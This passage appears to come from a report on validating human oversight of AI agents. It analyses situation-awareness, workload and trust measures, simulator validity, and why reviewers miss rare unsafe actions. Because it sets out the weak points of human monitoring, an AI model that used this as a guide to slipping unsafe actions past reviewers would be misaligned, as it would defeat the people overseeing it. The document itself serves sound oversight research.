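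An accurate overall estimate is not enough. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that Lee and See also wanted trust to have resolution, so that it changes when the system's capabilities change, and specificity, so that it distinguishes between situations. Suppose two thirds of the outputs of Ben's system are file changes, 95% of which are right, and one third are payments, 50% of which are right. If Ben expects 80% of each to be right, his overall estimate is correct, but he trusts the payments far too much.

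One way to measure this is to have Ben state the probability p that each output is right, before he learns the answer. The Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of such forecasts, is the average of

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If Ben says 80% every time, his score will be about 0.16. If he says 95% for file changes and 50% for payments, it will fall to about 0.115. The company should not use these scores to compare Ben with Ana, however. She could get about 0.01 just by saying 99% every time, because her system is so seldom wrong.

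The company must also measure trust more than once. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did a memory task with an automated aid and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. Their changes in trust showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome, and a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience against what came before. A single rating at the end of the company's trial could therefore depend too much on the system's last few outputs. The S-TIAS is short enough to use repeatedly, but it has the same problem with units as the full scale, so it would need to accompany estimates of how often the system is right.

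For a rating to measure trust, people also need to have something to lose, since Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a review of experimental methods, found that studies often don't fully incorporate vulnerability. If a wrong approval has no consequences for a reviewer in the trial, her rating may reflect her general impression of the agent more than her willingness to depend on it.

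Rare faults are the hardest case. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and its faults are independent, an overseer has a 13% chance of seeing no faults in the first 200 outputs she checks (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). She might then reasonably conclude that the system is almost perfect. The company could put known faults into the trial to see whether she recognises the situations in which the system fails, but it would have to choose those faults well, and it may not know about the most dangerous ones. It would also have to observe whether she checks more carefully when her trust is low, because an accurate estimate of the system's reliability helps her stop faults only if she acts on it.

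## Do the scores predict how well people perform?

People with higher situation awareness scores tend to perform somewhat better, but the relation is too weak for a company to use the scores to predict which of its supervisors will miss a dangerous action. Workload ratings have no fixed relation to performance, because people can often maintain it by working harder. Trust scores are poor predictors of how much people rely on a system.

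### How Endsley arrived at 0.46

Endsley reviewed 243 studies and concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well, although SAGAT was better at detecting differences between conditions. Endsley and Sasangohar report from the review that awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies with objective measures, and that the average correlation was 0.46.

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues objected to how Endsley had calculated such figures. They were responding to a version published before the 2021 print edition. Endsley had scored each paper on whether any measure of awareness predicted any measure of performance. A paper scored 1 if it reported at least one significant positive correlation, meaning one so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. It scored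 0.5 if its best result was only marginally significant, with a limit of 10%. She calculated the average correlation from only the significant and marginal results.

Bakdash and colleagues collected all 241 correlations reported in detail in 38 of the 46 papers that Endsley had used. Only 117 were significant and positive. The average of all 241 was 0.29, and they estimated that 92% of the effects were below 0.46.

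### How filtering inflates an average

Half of the 38 papers had 24 participants or fewer, and correlations from such small groups vary a lot by chance. If the true correlation were 0.29 and many researchers each tested 24 people, about a third of them would find a correlation below 0.08 or above 0.48.

The smallest correlation that counts as significant depends on the number of participants, n:

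minimum r = t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is a value from a standard statistical table, about 1.72 for 24 people and a 5% limit. The minimum is then 0.34, so a researcher who found exactly the true value of 0.29 would have a non-significant result. Allowing marginal results lowers the minimum only to 0.27. Studies that happened to find a weak relation drop out of the average, while studies that happened to find a strong one stay in.

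The effect is large. If every study had 24 participants and we averaged only the significant results, we would expect roughly the following:

| True correlation | Share of results that are significant | Average of the significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.42 |
| 0.29 | 41% | 0.47 |
| 0.46 | 75% | 0.53 |

This procedure would therefore produce an average of about 0.46 even if the true correlation were much lower. If awareness were unrelated to performance, the average would still be 0.42.

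The share of significant results is more informative. It was 117 out of 241 (49%), far more than the 5% expected by chance, so there is probably a real relation, but one weaker than 0.46.

Endsley's scoring also makes the 89% figure less impressive than it looks. The papers typically reported three correlations for each measure of awareness, and one significant result was enough for a full score. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, Bakdash and colleagues calculated that the chance of at least one success in three is

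1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

With five correlations it would be 93%. A paper could therefore earn a full score mainly by reporting many results.

They acknowledge that their own average of 0.29 has problems too. They did not search for other studies, and the average leaves out 139 results that researchers had either not reported or described only as non-significant. Including these would probably have lowered the average. If we count them as non-significant, the share of significant results falls from 49% to 31%.

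Ten of the papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One of the 38 papers had ten participants but analysed its data as if there were 54, and reported a correlation of 0.32 as significant. With ten people, the correlation would have had to be at least 0.55 to be significant.

### Endsley's reply and the wider evidence

Bakdash and colleagues (2021) followed the critique with a systematic review of 77 papers, which contained 678 correlations between performance and ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26. The plausible range for an individual result was −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness scores may perform slightly worse. They concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

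*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a "moderate" relation between situation awareness and performance. This seems to fit the lower estimates, since researchers often use "moderate" for correlations of around 0.3, but the word alone cannot settle the dispute. Only some of the 265 effects concerned performance, because the meta-analysis also covered seven factors that may influence awareness.

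Endsley and Sasangohar reply that Bakdash and colleagues ignored which aspects of awareness should matter for which aspects of performance. This is a reasonable point about averages. Suppose a hospital supervisor's answers about file deletions correlate at 0.52 with how many dangerous deletions she stops, and her answers about network speed do not correlate with it. The average is 0.26, which understates how useful the questions about deletions are.

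But Endsley's procedure kept whichever results were significant, and in a study of 24 people that depends heavily on luck, so it did not identify the relevant questions. The wide range in the 2021 review suggests that some links may well be much stronger than others, but to show this, researchers would have to name the stronger links in advance.

For a safety case, the range matters more than the exact average, because the hospital's own SAGAT questions could fall anywhere within it.

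### What these correlations mean for a group of supervisors

If awareness and performance scores both follow a bell curve and are related in a straight line, the chance that a person above the median on awareness is also above the median on performance is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

with the arcsine in radians. Without any relation, it would be 50%. We can also calculate how many of the worst performers would have reassuring awareness scores:

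| Correlation | Chance that someone above the median on awareness is above it on performance | Share of the worst-performing tenth who are above the median on awareness |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 45% | 60% |
| 0.26 | 58% | 32% |
| 0.46 | 65% | 19% |
| 0.60 | 70% | 10% |

Suppose the hospital has 100 supervisors and picks the 50 with the best awareness scores to watch its AI agents. With a correlation of 0.26, about 29 of the 50 would be in the top half for performance, compared with 25 if the hospital had chosen at random. About three of the ten worst performers would also be picked. Even with Endsley's correlation of 0.46, about two of those ten would be picked.

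Part of the weakness may lie in the measurements. Random errors in both scores reduce the correlation between them:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of awareness score × reliability of performance score).

If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.26 would imply a true one of 0.47. Awareness itself could therefore predict performance better than the scores do, which would support Endsley's theory that awareness matters for performance. But the hospital has only the scores, so it needs the observed correlation of 0.26 to judge how well they predict performance.

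The relationship between scores and performance may also not be linear. Someone supervising an agent could need to know that it is deleting patient records but gain nothing from knowing the order in which it deletes them. If so, very low scores would be a useful warning, but the difference between good and excellent scores would mean little.

### An air traffic control comparison

*Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) compared several measures of awareness in the same people. Twelve air traffic control instructors, averaging almost 19 years' experience, each controlled traffic in five half-hour simulations. They rated themselves on a version of SART in one simulation, answered SAGAT questions in another and SPAM questions by telephone in a third. In the remaining two, actors playing pilots and colleagues made deliberate mistakes, such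 as reporting the wrong altitude, and the researchers recorded which mistakes the instructors caught. The instructors handled one of these two alone and the other with an assistant.

The researchers measured performance in two ways. An expert observer counted how many of 27 aspects of the instructor's work were less than satisfactory, and how many control actions remained at the end, since an efficient controller leaves fewer. The two measures agreed poorly, with correlations from −0.47 to 0.14 in four of the simulations, so an awareness score could hardly have predicted both well in the same way.

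The researchers then looked for the combination of awareness and NASA-TLX scales that best predicted each measure of performance. The percentages below are the variation that each combination accounted for, after a correction for the small number of participants:

| Awareness measure | Expert's evaluation | Actions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| SART | 35%, together with mental demand | 27%, but more "understanding" went with more actions remaining |
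| SAGAT | 14%, from questions about the future | 74%, together with effort |
| SPAM | 53%, together with mental demand | 13%, from response times to questions about the future |
| Mistakes caught when working alone | 69%, together with time pressure | No contribution; NASA-TLX's performance scale accounted for 29% |

The SAGAT figure of 74% combines two opposite relationships. Instructors who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer actions remaining, but those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more. The four who did well only on the present averaged 24 remaining actions, compared with eight for the two who did well only on the future. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers may concentrate on the present at the expense of the future.

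This finding supports Endsley's point that different aspects of awareness relate differently to performance. It also shows the risk of assuming that a higher score is better, because questions only about the present might have given the less efficient controllers higher scores.

All these percentages are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The researchers also included a scale in the prediction if its contribution had up to a 15% probability of arising by chance, so some scales may have qualified by luck. The 69% figure for catching mistakes may have another explanation, because the expert who evaluated the instructors had also planned the mistakes. He would presumably have evaluated someone less favorably after seeing them miss one.

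Catching mistakes is the part of the study closest to reviewing an AI agent's actions. These experienced instructors caught only 50% of the mistakes alone and 54% with an assistant. Those who did well alone did not tend to do well with the assistant, but each simulation had only four scored mistakes, so one lucky catch could raise a person's score by 25 percentage points.

Awareness scores from the other simulations did little to predict who would catch the mistakes. None of SART, SAGAT or SPAM predicted how many an instructor caught alone. When instructors worked with an assistant, correct SAGAT answers about the present accounted for 20% of the variation in mistakes caught, and the time taken to pick up the telephone for a SPAM question accounted for 33%. Those who took longer to pick up caught more mistakes, perhaps because they were unwilling to take their eyes off the traffic. A company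 that treated quick responses as a sign of good awareness would therefore have preferred instructors who caught fewer mistakes.

The same answers about the present were therefore associated with both catching more mistakes and leaving more work unfinished. A company that wants to use SAGAT scores for its AI reviewers should first decide which of these outcomes it cares about. If it wants the reviewers to stop unsafe actions, evidence that a score predicts how quickly they clear the queue would not support its claim.

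### Why workload ratings and performance come apart

In the same air traffic control study, higher mental demand was associated with worse evaluations in the SART simulation but better ones in the SPAM simulation. Durso and colleagues called mental demand an unreliable predictor. Theories of workload suggest this kind of inconsistency is to be expected.

Yeh and Wickens argued in 1988 that performance depends on how much effort people put in, how efficiently they use it and how much their tasks compete for the same mental resources. People's workload ratings depend largely on total effort and working memory demands, so trying harder can raise a rating without harming performance.

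More effort improves performance only on some tasks. *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) explains Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow's distinction between resource-limited and data-limited tasks. Performance on a resource-limited task, such as remembering nine digits, depends on how much mental effort a person can give it. Performance on a data-limited task, such as reading a small, blurred letter on an eye chart, depends on the quality of the information, so concentrating harder does not help.

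A person reviewing an AI agent's actions can face either kind of limit. If the approval screen lists every file the agent wants to change, she can catch more problems by reading more carefully. But she will miss a harmful change however hard she tries if the screen shows only "update settings". She might still rate her workload as low in that case because there is so little to read.

Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews (2019) grouped the possible patterns into associations, insensitivities and dissociations. In an association, two measures of workload point in the same direction. In an insensitivity, one changes and the other does not, and in a dissociation they point in opposite directions. A single reviewer could show all three patterns. Suppose she needs one minute to check a request properly, and catches 95% of the unsafe actions in the requests she checks. The effort ratings below, and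 the catch rates for boredom and for glancing, are invented for illustration:

| Requests per hour | What the reviewer does | Effort rating | Unsafe actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gets bored and stops paying attention | 20 | 75% |
| 30 | Checks everything comfortably | 40 | 95% |
| 55 | Checks everything by working hard | 75 | 95% |
| 120 | Works flat out, checks half and approves the rest unread | 90 | 48% |
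| 120 | Gives up and glances at everything | 40 | 10% |

As requests rise from 30 to 55 an hour, her effort almost doubles, but the share of unsafe actions that get through her review doesn't change. Her performance is insensitive to the added load here, so her effort rating is the more useful measure, and the company could use it to see that she has little capacity left. From 55 to 120 requests an hour, if she keeps trying, her effort rises and her performance falls, which is an association. If she gives up, both fall, and her effort rating drops to 40, the same as when she was catching 95% of unsafe actions.

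A correlation between effort and performance would therefore depend on which workloads the company tested. If it tested only 30 and 55 requests an hour, it would find no relation and might wrongly conclude that workload does not matter. It could look for the hidden strain by giving the reviewer a second task, such as responding to occasional messages. Vogl and colleagues note that two resource-limited tasks compete with each other, so she should handle the messages less well as the reviewing gets harder, even while she still catches the unsafe actions.

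Low workload can also be dangerous when people supervise automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues discuss the "lumberjack effect", a meta-analytic finding that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works but makes performance worse when it fails. They attribute the worse performance to lost situation awareness. If a company gave its AI agent more autonomy, workload ratings might fall while reviewers became less able to deal with a failure. A trial in which the agent never failed would show only the benefits of the added autonomy.

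### Trust scores and observed reliance

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that compared people's trust ratings with their reliance on automation ("dependence"). The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. By contrast, TIAS scores were strongly related to people's stated intentions to use systems they had only read about.

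One reason is that reliance depends on more than trust. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists the automation's accuracy, task difficulty and people's experience with the automation as other influences. A reviewer who distrusts an AI agent may still accept its analysis of a 200-page contract because she has no time to read it. She may trust it much more with a two-line email but still check the email, because that takes five seconds.

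Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. A company that improved its agent and saw a large rise in trust should therefore expect a smaller rise in how often reviewers accept its actions. If the same is true in reverse, a fault in the agent could cause trust to fall sharply while reviewers went on accepting most of its actions. The lower trust scores would then make reviewers look more careful than they were.

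Researchers have also studied where people look, which is a closer measure of monitoring than acceptance is. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a NASA study, followed up earlier observations that people who trust automation more may look at it less. Such a relation would be useful, but people can look at something without noticing its errors. For example, a reviewer can look at a payment request for ten seconds and miss a wrong account number.

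Even if trust scores predicted reliance perfectly, they would not predict how many faults a person catches. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 outputs, five of which are faulty, and each accepts 95. If one rejects the five faulty outputs and the other rejects five sound ones, they have relied on the system equally often, but the first has caught every fault and the second none. For a safety case, the company would need to know how trust scores relate to the acceptance of faulty outputs. If faults are rare, reviewers' overall acceptance rates will provide very little evidence about this, because nearly all the outputs they accept will be sound.

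### Simulators and real operations

Much of this evidence comes from simulators and laboratory tasks. SAGAT requires freezing the task, so its correlations with performance come mainly from simulations. The air traffic control comparison also tested SPAM and SART in a simulator, with fictitious airspace, though the participants were experienced professionals in the same kind of work.

Moens and colleagues found reports of where researchers had used 25 tools for measuring situation awareness. They had used 21 in simulations and 12 in real-life settings, with nine used in both. These figures count tools, not studies, so they don't show what share of the evidence comes from real work. A tool used in real life only once would still count among the 12.

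Evidence about trust and reliance has a similar limitation. To find out how the automation's reliability affects them, an experimenter has to control how often it fails, which is much easier and safer in a laboratory than in a hospital or a control room. Laboratory participants have little to lose from accepting a bad recommendation, so they may not rely on automation the way a nurse responsible for a patient would.

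Researchers disagree about how far findings from simpler tasks apply to complex work. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2019) presented data from an industrial process-control scenario that they said contradicted the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues responded by examining whether this criticism was relevant to complex real-world settings. If experts dispute whether such a well-known effect applies to trained operators in a realistic plant, a company has little basis for assuming that a correlation of 0.26 from other people's simulators will hold for its own reviewers.

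## How much do test conditions change the scores?

Test conditions can affect a score more than the system being tested does. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 2023), average SAGAT scores differed by 19 percentage points between groups of drivers who had done different writing exercises, but by only one point between an accurate in-vehicle assistant and an inaccurate one. Effects like this may cancel out when a company compares two approval screens under the same conditions, but not when it compares one score with a fixed pass mark.

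### Earlier tasks and delays

Hart describes two ways other tasks can affect a NASA-TLX rating. In a context effect, a task seems easier or harder because of what came just before it. In a range effect, people fit the scale to the tasks they meet in the experiment. For example, someone who has reviewed only simple requests from an AI agent might give the hardest of them an 80, but might have given it a 40 after a week of reviewing complicated contracts.

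Experiments on context effects have had conflicting results. Fischer (1995), in *The Effect of Previous Levels of Workload in a Simulated Flight Task*, compared two earlier experiments and ran a third. In the first, by Hancock and colleagues, people kept a small animated aircraft inside a circle. They did a medium task, then an easy, medium or hard one, then the medium task again. Their ratings of the medium task rose after the easy task and fell after the hard one. Moroney and colleagues found no reliable effect in a flight simulator, where they varied the difficulty by changing the crosswind. Fischer used the simulator with the first experiment's order of tasks and found no effect either. Each experiment had 12 participants:

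| Experiment | Average NASA-TLX rating of the easy, medium and hard tasks | Did the earlier task change later ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues (1992) | 20, 40, 70 | Yes |
| Moroney and colleagues (1993) | 33, 36, 44 | No |
| Fischer (1995) | 42, 48, 64 | No |

Fischer suggested that the range of difficulty might explain the conflict, since the ratings covered 50 points in the first experiment but only 11 and 22 in the others. *In Search of Workload Context Effects Using a Compensatory Tracking Task* (Voorheis, Moroney and colleagues, 2005) returned to a tracking task, again with 12 people, and found no effect. With so few participants, these experiments could easily have missed a shift of several points. In *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking*, people rated the same low level of difficulty 56.9 on average before a hard phase and 51.6 after it. A context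 effect would lower the second rating, but practice could also have caused the drop.

The order of tasks may affect scores when people rate a whole session at once. *Peak-End Effects for Subjective Mental Workload Ratings* describes an experiment in which everyone did the same three tasks, one harder than the others. Ratings of mental demand and effort for the session were higher when the hard task came last. The overall score was also higher, but the difference could be due to chance. A company that collects ratings at the end of a shift should therefore check whether the last hour was typical.

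Delaying a workload rating seems to affect individual ratings more than the average. Eggemeier, Crabtree and LaPointe (1983), in *The Effect of Delayed Report on Subjective Ratings of Mental Workload*, had 48 people do a memory task and rate it on SWAT, an alternative to NASA-TLX, either immediately or later. The delay did not significantly change the average, but many people gave a different rating after the delay. *The Effect of Intervening Task Performance on Subjective Workload Ratings* also reports no significant change in the average, even when people did other memory tasks before rating the first. That experiment spread 30 people over five conditions, so it could have detected only large effects.

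To counter context and range effects, Hart suggests giving people examples or instructions that fix the meaning of the scale. A company could have every reviewer work through the same easy hour and the same hard hour before the trial. This would make its scores more comparable with each other, but not with those of a company that used different examples.

### Practice, training and mood

People often improve during a trial. In *Mental workload task modeled on office work*, participants completed significantly more e-mails in their second session than in their first, and working adults and students completed different numbers. A company that has reviewers test its old approval screen in the morning and its new one in the afternoon could therefore mistake the effect of practice for a better design. To reduce this risk, half the reviewers should start with the old screen and half with the new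 one. If the company needs to know how trained reviewers perform, it should also let them practise until their results level off.

Inexperienced participants may also misunderstand the form. On the NASA-TLX performance scale, a low number means good performance, but *Beyond performance*, a study of trainee pilots, found that nearly half of them had read the scale backwards. If a reviewer who thinks she did well ticks 80 when she means 20, she adds 60 points to one of six ratings, which raises her raw score by 10 points.

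The largest effect of people's state on these scores comes from the driving study. Zieger and colleagues put 48 students in a simulated car that mostly drove itself. Beforehand, 16 students wrote for 12 minutes about a happy memory, 16 about an angry memory and 16 about the previous day's schedule. Everyone then drove with two robot assistants. One always gave correct information, while the other was wrong one time in three, such as warning of rain when there was fog ahead. The simulation stopped twice during each drive for SAGAT questions.

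The happy group answered 69.5% of the perception questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for the neutral group and 86.3% for the angry group. The gap between the happy and neutral groups was wider on the comprehension questions, where they scored 40.2% and 64.8%. Students averaged 65.5% overall with the accurate assistant and 64.5% with the inaccurate one, which was not a significant difference.

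Happiness may not have caused the low scores. The happy group's self-rated happiness rose only from 3.93 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, which could be due to chance. The neutral group started at 4.56, so they were at least as happy before the writing exercise as the happy group was after it. Remembering a happy event may have distracted people without making them feel much happier. Nobody tested awareness before the exercise, so the happy group may instead have been less observant from the start. Neither explanation would reassure a company, because either way two groups of 16 people got very different scores with the same system.

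A simpler explanation for the small effect of the assistant's accuracy is that students could answer most of the SAGAT questions by looking at the road. The questions were about what was visible there and what might happen next. Questions about the assistant's warnings might have shown a difference.

More worryingly, trust scores on the TIAS did not differ significantly between the accurate assistant, which averaged 4.89 out of 7, and the inaccurate one, which averaged 4.66. The NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly either. When McGrath and colleagues had people read descriptions of good and bad systems, the average trust scores were more than 1.5 points apart. But those descriptions told people what the system had done wrong, whereas these students had to notice the errors while sitting in a moving car. Trust scores based on descriptions may therefore exaggerate how well a trust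 scale detects faults in use.

### Scenarios and observers

The choice of scenario can also raise or lower workload scores. In *Assessment of Drivers' Mental Workload by Multimodal Measures during Auditory-Based Dual-Task Driving*, NASA-TLX scores averaged 32.4, 42.0 and 52.2 for tasks of low, medium and high difficulty. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, ratings of mental workload on a multitasking test rose from 0.39 in an easy session to 0.64 in a hard one. A workload measure should detect such differences, but they mean that if a company set its NASA-TLX pass mark at 45, the same system could pass in a medium scenario and fail in a hard one. The safety case needs to show that the scenarios are as hard as the job, including its worst days.

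People may also work harder when they know someone is testing them. Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues reported in 2014 that hospital staff cleaned their hands about three times as often when an auditor was in sight, according to electronic counters on the dispensers. Reviewers in a trial know the company will count their mistakes, so they may read requests they would skim at work. This would improve their results and probably raise their effort ratings. A company that saw high effort and few misses might conclude that the job is demanding but safe, even though reviewers would put in less effort and miss more at work.

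### The same task in virtual and real buildings

Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, tested directly whether a simulation gives the same scores as the real-world task. Each participant guarded two computer servers in separate campus buildings and had to stop "hackers" who entered the server rooms and keep the servers from overheating. Two patrolling robots helped by sending alerts to a phone. Fourteen people did the task in the real buildings, and 14 did it on a screen in a virtual copy with the same floor plans. The virtual robots moved at the real robots' speed, and people in the virtual version moved at their own measured walking pace.

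Everyone completed three 15-minute trials. The researchers paused each trial four times for SAGAT questions and collected trust ratings and weighted NASA-TLX scores after it. These were the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust | No significant difference |
| SAGAT | No significant difference |
| Protecting servers from hackers, third trial | 0.88 in the real buildings, 0.91 in the virtual ones; not significant |
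| NASA-TLX, all trials | No significant difference |
| NASA-TLX, third trial | 0.70 in the real buildings, 0.58 in the virtual ones; significant |
| Mental demand, third trial | Significantly higher in the virtual buildings |
| Physical demand, third trial | Significantly higher in the real buildings |

Dallas and colleagues conclude that the simulation is a "high-fidelity proxy" for approximating performance and general human factors, but the data support a weaker conclusion. With 14 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Failing to find a difference in trust or awareness therefore does not show that there was none. The difference in workload, about 11 points on a 100-point scale, is also uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to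 22 points, and the difference was significant only in the third trial.

The two groups also did the task differently. Most people in the real buildings stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens, while those in the virtual buildings patrolled more often. Several people in the virtual buildings complained that they walked too slowly, although the researchers had matched their speed. People in the real buildings compared the robots to security cameras or pagers, while those in the virtual buildings described them as assistants. Similar average scores can therefore come from different behaviour.

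This may have affected what the SAGAT scores could predict. People with higher scores performed better in the virtual buildings, but there was no significant relation in the real ones. Dallas and colleagues suggest that patrolling depends on predicting where the next problem will be, whereas people in the monitoring room were limited by how fast they could reach the servers. This is plausible, but the real-world estimates were too imprecise to show that the relation differs between the two settings. Even so, a company should not assume that a correlation found in its simulator will hold at work.

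Earlier comparisons are inconsistent too. Dallas and colleagues describe one in which situation awareness was the same in virtual and real search-and-rescue tasks, and another in which it was higher after virtual training. The virtual training in the second included robot failures that were too dangerous to stage in reality, so exposure to those failures, rather than the virtual setting, may explain the difference.

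### Relative and absolute validity

A simulator has relative validity if it ranks designs correctly and absolute validity if it gives the same values as real operation. Suppose reviewers miss 5% of unsafe actions with screen A and 10% with screen B in a simulator, but 15% with A and 30% with B in operation. The simulator has relative validity for these two screens, because A is better in both places, but it does not have absolute validity. If the highest acceptable miss rate is 12%, both screens pass in the simulator but would fail in operation.

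If the relation between the two settings is a straight line, then

value at work = a + b × value in the test.

The ranking is correct if b is positive and both screens have the same a and b. To apply a pass mark directly to the test result, the company needs a to be 0 and b to be 1, at least near the pass mark. It could correct the result if it knew a and b (0 and 3 in this example), but to learn them it would have to measure misses at work as well. A fixed pass mark therefore needs much stronger evidence about the simulator than a comparison does.

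The server experiment tested only one system, so it cannot show relative validity, but it does suggest how a simulator could rank designs wrongly. Mental demand was higher in the virtual buildings and physical demand was higher in the real ones. A display that saved people from working out when a server would overheat might therefore reduce workload most in the simulator, while a remote control that saved them a walk might reduce it most in real buildings. A company that wants to compare designs in a simulator should first check that the simulator ranks a few of them in the same order as real use does.

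The frequency of faults can also reverse a ranking. Suppose screen B adds a warning that flags 95% of unsafe actions and 5% of safe ones. If one action in ten is unsafe in the trial, 68% of the warnings are correct, so reviewers learn to take them seriously. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe at work, only about 2% are correct, and reviewers may start to ignore them, so screen B could do worst at work even if it did best in the trial.

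### When faults are rare

A company has a practical reason to put many unsafe actions in its trial. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 actions to see 30 unsafe ones, but only 300 if one in ten is unsafe. Reviewers in the trial also expect unsafe actions because their task is to find them, whereas at work they may approve hundreds of actions in a row without finding anything wrong.

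People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial version of airport baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered pictures for tools. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, about 16% when one picture in ten did, and about 30% when one in 100 did.

Signal detection theory offers an explanation. Suppose each action gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, x. For safe actions, x averages 0, and for unsafe ones it averages d′, a measure of how well she can tell the two apart. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She rejects an action when x is above a threshold c. If a share p of the actions is unsafe and she wants to make as few errors as possible, the best threshold is

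c = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′.

As p gets smaller, c rises. She needs more suspicion before she rejects anything, because nearly every action that looks slightly odd will be safe. With a d′ of 2.5, the formula gives:

| Share of actions that are unsafe | Threshold | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 89% | 11% |
| 10% | 2.13 | 64% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.09 | 28% | 0.1% |
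| 0.1% | 4.01 | 7% | 0.003% |

The reviewer's ability to tell safe from unsafe actions is the same in every row. The table shows that a reviewer can catch fewer unsafe actions without becoming less skilled or making more mistakes overall. It is not a forecast, because the people in the baggage experiment missed far fewer rare targets than this formula might suggest.

A reviewer should also consider that missing an unsafe action is worse than rejecting a safe one. If it is 100 times worse, (1 − p) / p in the formula becomes (1 − p) / 100p, and she should catch 89% of unsafe actions even when only 1% are unsafe. But she may find this hard to keep up at work, because a colleague complains the same day if she rejects a safe action, and she may never hear about an unsafe one she approved.

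Some of the misses may be easier to prevent. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the extra misses for rare targets largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. This suggests that people had got used to answering "nothing there" and sometimes pressed the key too soon. A company could give its reviewers a few seconds to withdraw an approval before the agent acts, but that would help only when a reviewer realises her mistake, not when an unsafe action looks safe to her.

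People also get worse at monitoring during long sessions. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A 15-minute trial like those in the server experiment would end before most of it appeared. SAGAT could also hide it, because stopping the task every few minutes breaks up the monotony.

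Even a moderate fall in detection matters for the safety claim. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions a day, one unsafe action got through each day when reviewers caught 90%. If they catch 90% in the trial but only 70% at work, three get through. The baggage results make a fall of this size plausible, but the participants were not trained reviewers and searched pictures for only an hour or two. Wolfe and colleagues also did not test a target rate as low as one in 1,000. The company would therefore have to measure the fall in its own reviewers.

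Workload ratings are unlikely to reveal how many unsafe actions a reviewer missed. A reviewer who rarely finds anything may report low demand because she has little to do, or high demand because boredom makes it hard to concentrate. The performance scale cannot reveal the misses either, because she has no reason to mark herself down for actions she does not know she missed.

Trust scores could even rise while detection gets worse. If the share of an agent's actions that are unsafe falls from one in ten to one in 1,000, a reviewer with calibrated trust should trust the agent more, but she may also catch a smaller share of the unsafe actions that remain. An unchanged score would not be reassuring either, since the TIAS barely distinguished between the two assistants in the driving study.

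The company could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to two groups and giving both the same kinds of action for a full shift, with one action in ten unsafe for the first group and one in 100 for the second. It would then compare the groups' NASA-TLX scores, trust scores and the share of unsafe actions each caught. If the second group caught a smaller share but the scores were the same, the company could not use the scores to detect this problem. A rate of one in 100 is still much higher than one in 1,000, so the company would also need to plant harmless imitations of unsafe actions in ordinary work, at long intervals and without telling reviewers when, and count how many they stopped.

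## What score is good enough, and how many participants does it take to show it?

A company can test its reviewers by planting fake unsafe actions and counting how many they stop, but it has to decide how many they must stop to pass. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long faced the same problem, and neither group relies on a workload or situation awareness score alone. Pass marks for these scores usually come from an older system or from expert judgement. Even when the pass mark is sensible, a test often has too few participants to show that a system meets it.

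### Integrated system validation

Integrated system validation is a performance test of a complete system, with trained operators in realistic scenarios. For a nuclear power plant, crews take a simulated control room through start-ups, equipment failures and accidents. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, in *Integrated System Validation* (1997), a report also known as NUREG/CR-6393, set out criteria that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could use to review such tests. They treat validation as an inference from performance in the simulator to performance in the real plant. The inference needs four forms of validity:

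| Form of validity | What it requires | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | The simulator, crews and scenarios resemble the real ones | Instructors take the place of ordinary operators |
| Performance representation | The measures cover what matters for safety and have sound criteria | The test measures only what the plant does and ignores the crew's workload |
| Test design | Nothing in the procedure distorts the link between the system and the results | The best crews get all the difficult scenarios |
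| Statistical conclusion | The data support a conclusion about performance beyond the test | Only a few crews take part |

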